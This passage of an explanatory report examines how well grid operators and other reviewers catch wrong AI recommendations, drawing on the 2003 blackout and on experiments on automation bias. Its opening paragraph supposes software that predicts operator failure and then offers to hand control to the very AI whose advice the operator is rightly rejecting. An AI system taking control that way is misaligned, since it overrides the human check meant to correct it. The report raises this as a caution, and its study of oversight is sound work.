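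Abbas and colleagues also trained a model on logs of the plant, the alarms and the participants' actions to predict who would fail to handle a fault, and report an accuracy of 95.8%. They suggest that software could use such predictions to alert a supervisor or ask for permission to take over the recovery. In the training data, however, people who departed from the AI's advice tended to recover more slowly, because the advice was good. The model might therefore predict failure for an operator who is rightly resisting bad advice, and the software might then offer to hand control to the system giving that advice.

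Nearly all the participants were students, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn that working operators may behave differently. Experience could help or hurt performance. The PNNL participant was very experienced, and he trusted his own judgement enough to refuse bad advice but also to drop a step he needed.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Operators ran out of time in the Iberian blackout of 2025 but had plenty in the North American blackout of 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in Ontario and eight US states. AI played no part in the 2003 blackout, but operators relied on software to alert them to problems, and that software failed without warning. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the events in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

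| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software at FirstEnergy, a grid company in Ohio, stops working |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company calls about a line that has briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy's operators have no alarm for it |
| 15:05 | A first 345 kV line disconnects after touching a tree |
| 15:32 | A second line disconnects in the same way |
| 15:41 | A third disconnects, the one from the 14:32 call |
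| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the failures spread beyond control |

For more than an hour, nobody in FirstEnergy's control room realised that the alarms had stopped. The first of these line failures came an hour before the loss of the Sammis–Star line. The task force calculated that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed could have prevented the wider collapse. Operators who believed their grid was healthy had no reason to consider such a drastic step.

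The process-industry handbook gives a failure rate of one in a hundred when operators have 40 minutes to respond to a clear signal. The operators in Ohio had longer than that, but they had no clear signal, so the extra time helped very little.

An AI tool that stopped in the same way would also leave the operator with a quiet screen and nothing to approve. As a simple remedy, the tool could send a signal every minute while it is running, and a separate program could sound an alarm if the signal stops. This would detect a crash, but not a tool that keeps running on old data.

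FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the servers had failed and restarted them at 15:08, but they did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working again. Other companies telephoned with reports that didn't match what the operators could see. These calls were the kind of independent evidence that a human check needs, but the operators did not put them together in time. An operator who gets one odd call and has a quiet alarm screen will naturally suspect the caller's information first. If a rule had required operators to check the alarm system after any such conflict, the check would have taken a few minutes at 14:32.

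### Catches, and why few appear in the record

An analyst did catch a software error that day. MISO, the organisation that oversaw the reliability of FirstEnergy's grid, ran a state estimator that began to give bad results at about 12:15. The analyst noticed that the calculated values didn't fit the measurements. According to the task force, he traced the problem to a line that the software showed as in service although it had disconnected, corrected the line's status and got a good solution. The fault was almost exactly the one in the overloaded-line example.

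To do the work, he had switched off the function that ran the estimator automatically every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but by then the model was missing another disconnected line, and the estimator was not fully back in automatic operation until 16:04, about two minutes before the loss of Sammis–Star. A record of the analyst's correction alone would count as a success for human review. A fair count would also have to include that he left MISO without a working estimator for much of the afternoon.

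His catch is well documented only because a blackout followed. On an ordinary day, an analyst who corrects the status of a line would leave only a log entry. Investigators write long reports about the errors that cause damage, so a collection of incident reports will make operators look worse than they are.

Suppose that AI tools at a group of grid companies make 200 wrong recommendations in a year. Operators catch 180 of them, or 90%. Of the 20 they approve, 18 do no harm and two cause outages. Someone who reads only the two outage reports will find that the operator failed both times, which suggests a catch rate of zero.

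Collecting success stories as well does not solve the problem. If the companies investigated every refusal and confirmed all 180 catches, they would know of 182 errors and calculate a catch rate of 99%. They would still miss the 18 harmless errors, because nobody investigates an approved action that turned out fine. Those errors matter because the same error, such as an outdated breaker position, may do no damage on a mild evening but lead to an overloaded line on a hot afternoon.

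To find those 18, the companies would have to recheck a sample of approved actions against later, better information, such as corrected breaker positions. Rechecking a random tenth of the approved actions would find about two of the 18, which is enough to show that 99% is too high but not to establish 90%.

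## Evidence from aviation, medicine and other supervised work

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation, and Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the concept in the 1990s. Researchers now distinguish omission errors, in which a person relying on the system misses a problem that the system also missed, from commission errors, in which the person follows the system's wrong advice.

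The experiments below mainly measure commission errors, the only kind an approval step can stop. They provide little evidence about situations like the one in Ohio in 2003, when the alarms stopped and nobody noticed.

Medicine now supplies some of the most useful evidence, although Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) still describe the research there as limited. They cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. At that rate, a doctor who would be wrong in 20% of cases without help would be wrong in about 25% with faulty support.

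### Nurses with accurate and misleading predictions

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant viewed ten patients on a remote monitoring display and rated, from 0 to 10, their concern that each patient would soon need emergency care. The display always showed vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions it also showed an AI prediction of the risk, AI notes on the relevant data, or both.

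Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. These percentages describe shifts in the ratings, so they can't be converted into a catch rate. The evidence against the bad predictions was on the screen throughout. Sometimes even the AI's notes didn't support its prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, but participants still followed it.

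A grid operator is in a similar position when a prominent recommendation appears beside the data that could disprove it. A large "no violations" label might draw attention away from a small time stamp showing that a breaker reading is old. Operators have far more training than most of these participants, who were undergraduates, and they can phone a substation. The effect may therefore differ in size for operators, but a company should test for it on its own screens.

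The researchers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods want companies to test people and AI together with good, mediocre and poor AI output, because an average over all cases would hide failures when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and improves performance by 55% in each, but is wrong in the other five, where performance falls by 100%. The average is still a gain of about 47%, even though the human check failed in all five cases where it was needed.

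Asking operators whether the tool helps them is no substitute for such a test. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the same researchers, cites an experiment in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster.

### Pathologists who changed a correct answer

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) measured how often wrong advice overturns a judgement that a specialist had already got right, which the nursing experiment doesn't show. In the study, 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI model. For half of the images in each round, they had only ten seconds.

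An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the specialists switched sides of this threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Yet the AI improved the estimates on average. Without time pressure, their mean distance from the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A hospital that looked only at this average would miss that the switches introduced slightly more errors than they corrected.

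The 38 cases are 7% of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the figure does not show that the specialists caught 93% of the AI's errors. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the line in a quarter of the 560 (an invented figure), the 38 would be 27% of its errors. That percentage would still leave out cases where the specialist was wrong from the start and the AI confirmed the mistake.

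This happened equally often with and without the time pressure of a countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. With so few cases, the true rates could differ by about four percentage points in either direction. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

The measure behind much of this research is the weight of advice:

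weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose an operator plans to cut a power plant's output by 100 MW, the AI recommends cutting 200 MW, and the operator settles on 150 MW. The operator has moved 50 MW across a 100 MW gap, so the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically give outside advice a weight of about 0.3, and that general practitioners gave an AI's cancer-risk assessments a weight of about 0.54. In their later analysis of the pathology data, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the specialist's initial estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure.

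Moving halfway toward an adviser's recommendation is sensible if the adviser is about as good as you are and makes different mistakes. It is a poor way to review an AI's advice, because a reviewer should ideally accept good advice completely and ignore bad advice. It is also possible only when the advice is about a quantity. Time pressure might lead an operator to cut a plant's output by too much, but a breaker is either open or closed, so the relevant measure for switching is how often operators approve the wrong action.

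### Advice in medical emergencies

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides more encouraging evidence from people who work under severe time pressure. In the study, 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma-care providers had limited time to decide whether each of 12 simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure. They had no AI support for some patients, an AI summary of the patient's data for others, and the summary followed by a recommendation for the rest.

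Participants were more likely to decide correctly with the AI summary and recommendation than with no AI, although some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone made no significant difference to correct decisions compared with no AI, but it was not significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation, so the experiment doesn't establish that the recommendation helped. Neither kind of support slowed participants down.

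This experiment is the closest of those described here to control-room work, because qualified people did a version of their own job under time pressure. But its main result combines cases where the AI's recommendation was right with cases where it was wrong, so it is stronger evidence for using AI advice in emergencies than for relying on people to catch errors in that advice.

Studies may disagree about time pressure because some show people the AI's prediction before they make their own decision and others show it after. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments with non-specialists. In one, participants saw the AI's prediction first, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In the other, they made their own decision first, and those with more time were more willing to accept the AI's advice. People in a hurry seem to stay with whichever came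 first. If a switching tool presents its remedy as soon as a line overloads, a hurried operator will probably favour that remedy.

### Which errors reviewers miss

The largest of these experiments shows how much the catch rate depends on the type of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant checked ten figures, with the source table on the same screen.

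| What was wrong with the suggestion | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but participants had to understand and apply them. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and 79% of participants rejected it.

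The participants were lay people with little at stake, and more than half of the last seven suggestions were wrong, far more than an operator would see. The percentages therefore won't carry over to a control room, but operators probably also catch obvious errors more often than difficult ones. An operator can spot a misspelt substation name by comparing two pieces of text, but to notice a missing step in a switching sequence, they have to work out what the sequence should do. If a company tested its operators by planting only obvious errors, it might measure a catch rate of 82%. If half of its real errors were difficult, and operators caught 31% of those, the true rate would be about 57%.

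The experiment also provides evidence on what a company can learn from approval times. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, and they took the same time whether they judged correctly or not. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for other differences between people, slower participants caught more wrong suggestions but also rejected more correct ones.

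### Whether expertise protects people

Online workers want to finish quickly and usually know little about the task, so experiments with them may exaggerate the problem. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked for this pattern in earlier research. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter tested specialists on tasks from their own field. Among the studies that did find bias, five used online workers, two gave specialists an unfamiliar task, and three gave specialists their own kind of work and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten, so the survey's count is slightly off.)

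Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the literature arises because participants had no reason to review the advice properly. That is plausible, but the studies being compared also differ in other ways. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, which is harder than checking a fact about the present. A grid operator reviewing advice does both, checking the present state of the network and predicting what will happen after the switching.

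Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, made a more direct comparison between 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and judge whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received an opinion that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the opinion was right.

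In the easier rounds, where the picture showed everything a participant needed, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer, compared with 18.2% for the public. Kahn and colleagues think that military training and education about AI may explain the gap, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds. The public identified 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

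The figures from these experiments look comparable but have different denominators:

| Participants | Wrong advice followed | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | 18% to 69%, by type of error | All wrong suggestions of that type |
| Public (Kahn and colleagues) | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | 8.3% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
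| Pathology specialists (Rosbach and colleagues) | 7% | All estimates made with AI, including those where its advice was right |

The cadets' 8.3% counts only cases in which they switched to the AI's wrong answer. It excludes cases in which they had already chosen that answer before the AI agreed with it. An approval step would have let those errors through too, so the figure does not mean that the cadets caught the other 91.7%.

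On balance, expertise seems to help. In the pathology data, too, more experienced specialists relied less on the AI. Qualified operators will probably follow bad advice less often than online workers do. But expertise is little help when the operator and the AI rely on the same faulty data, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to show how experts respond after hundreds of correct recommendations in a row.

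### Rejecting good advice

Experts can also be too quick to reject recommendations. In MUFASA, a research project on air traffic control, controllers resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft. The researchers later replayed each controller's own solutions as if software had produced them. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* reports that the controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays, or 23.8%.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to try to explain the rejections in the first experiment. One possible reason was that controllers are inconsistent. The researchers repeated the same conflict four times among other traffic, and ten of the 14 solved it the same way every time by at least one measure, such as which aircraft they turned. The other four did so three times out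 of four. Some of the rejections may therefore have come from controllers who would have chosen a different solution that day anyway.

Another possibility was prejudice against machines. Westin and colleagues told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a colleague and some from automation. In questionnaires the controllers favoured the human source, but the stated source had little effect on what they did in the simulator. With only five participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

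A controller who rejects a workable solution in favour of another hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In the follow-up, the researchers told participants that the advice would always resolve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to look for alternatives. Grid congestion also has several acceptable remedies, so a high rejection rate may do little harm when operators have time to choose among them.

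Rejecting correct recommendations costs more if each refusal leads to a slower or more expensive remedy. The earlier example assumed that operators reject 5% of correct recommendations, or 49 of 980. At 24% they would reject 235. If these refusals cost $2,000 each, their total cost would rise from $98,000 to $470,000. The review would still be worthwhile if 2% of recommendations were wrong, but it would break even at about six errors per 1,000 recommendations instead of two.

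Kahn and colleagues give an extreme example of the harm operators can do by overruling an automated system. They report that the crew of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

They report that the public in their experiment rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of rounds and the cadets in 44.4%, but these figures shouldn't be read as false rejection rates. The percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The total for the public is 1,592, close to the 1,580 or so such rounds one would expect from 702 people with five easier rounds each and AI advice about 45% of the time. The total therefore appears to include rounds in which the participant was right from the start and the AI agreed. Those participants had no reason to change their answer, but they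 would be counted as rejecting the advice.

### Remedies that ask for more effort

A remedy for overreliance on AI can make people better at spotting wrong advice, or it can only make them more likely to reject advice in general, and much of the research can't distinguish the two effects. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept good AI advice and refuse bad advice. Thirteen reported how often people followed wrong advice, but only eight reported how often they failed to follow correct advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people.

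The best-supported remedy is to make people think before they accept the advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing. One version has reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance, so it probably helps reviewers catch more of the AI's errors. But part of the gain comes from general distrust of the AI. Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which delaying the recommendation, or asking for a provisional decision first, could make people accept less AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. Users also found such systems less useful.

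In the trauma experiment, the recommendation came at the end of each case, when many participants had already made up their minds. They used it as a check on their own decision, and their decisions improved without taking longer. The pathology specialists had also judged every image alone first, but they had done so two weeks earlier, and they still gave up 38 correct answers. A first judgement may protect people better if it is fresh in their minds.

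Having operators make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice suits switching planned for the next day, but it is harder to justify for the overloaded line. The operator needs eight minutes to notice the overload, diagnose it and choose a remedy. Checking the AI's proposal might then take three minutes, and if the operator rejects it, rescheduling a power plant takes six more. That adds up to 17 minutes, and the operator has only 15. An experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues cite supports showing the advice first in such cases, since people under time pressure answered faster that way and were about as accurate.

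Extra work can do harm when it is required only for rejecting a suggestion. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the right number whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This changed the participants' response bias. They rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, and so let more errors through. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical model. In a control room, where nearly all recommendations are right, the same change would improve accuracy further while letting more wrong actions reach the grid. This gives some experimental support to the earlier concern about requiring a written reason only for refusals.

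Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, but this had no measurable effect on how many errors they caught. The bonus was small, and it also couldn't give them the knowledge they needed to catch the difficult errors.

Choosing sceptical reviewers worked better. Participants who had expressed more negative views of AI in an earlier survey caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured sceptical participants. If only one suggestion in 50 were wrong, the harm from rejecting correct suggestions might outweigh the benefit of catching errors.

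### Explanations and confidence displays

There is only poor evidence that explanations help people spot bad recommendations. The notes in the nursing experiment barely changed anyone's rating. Raees and Papangelis found that two common types of explanation, one showing similar past cases and the other showing which inputs mattered most, had no effect on appropriate reliance. A deductive style of explanation did help, so the format may matter. But they also note that explanations have often led people to follow AI too much.

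Westin and colleagues found that a richer display had little effect on what trainee controllers did in the simulator, even though the trainees thought it helped them see why the automation had proposed a solution. They also warn that a well-designed explanation can hide an error. For the overloaded line, an explanation that the diverted power will take the parallel route would be wrong, even though it would be clear and logical.

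Confidence displays have no better record. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. Kahn and colleagues tested a similar cue, describing the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with the tested adviser and 4.6% with the other, while the public hardly distinguished between them. A confidence figure is useful to a reviewer only if it is lower when the advice is wrong. The cadets' response was sensible, but it could not help them catch errors in this experiment because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random under both descriptions.

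### Practice with automation that fails

Indirect evidence suggests that operators might catch more errors if they had seen the tool fail. Harvard D3 describes an experiment in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI of different quality. Those with visibly flawed AI spent longer on each application, checked the AI's claims and learned its weaknesses, while those with better AI worked faster and delegated more to it. Kahn and colleagues quote an earlier review that similarly found people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

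Encountering errors is not enough to make people better at catching them, though. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the first three suggestions were all wrong for half of the participants and all correct for the other half. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in how many later errors they caught or how much good advice they rejected. Participants who didn't recognise the early errors could not learn from them.

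Seeing a tool fail can also make people reject it when it is worth using. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people turned against algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms outperformed humans overall. Raees and Papangelis list a poor first impression among the factors that made reliance less appropriate. A grid company that trains operators on failures should therefore explain each failure, include sound recommendations in the training, and measure how often operators reject good advice before and after it. None of these experiments tested that kind of training, so its effect on the catch rate is unknown.

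### A second reviewer

Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the methods that improved reliance in their review. If two reviewers make mistakes independently and either can refuse a recommendation, they will catch more errors than one reviewer would. At the rates in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, two reviewers would catch 97% of the easy errors, compared with 82% for one. For the errors that only 31% of people caught, two reviewers would catch 52%. They would also reject more good advice. The correct suggestion that 79% of participants rejected would get past both reviewers only about 4% of the time.

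Two reviewers are unlikely to judge independently when both have seen the same recommendation. Beck and colleagues caution that when the same AI suggestion has influenced all the reviewers, their agreement can make their work look better than it is. If most people miss an error because it takes specialist knowledge to see, the second reviewer will often miss it for the same reason as the first.

A company can make the second opinion more independent by hiding the AI's recommendation from the second reviewer. For the next day's switching, a colleague could receive the forecast and the list of lines out for maintenance, work out a remedy and then compare it with the AI's. Congestion usually has several acceptable remedies, so the two will often differ without either being wrong. It is then more useful to check whether the colleague and the AI worked from the same grid state, including the position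 of each breaker.
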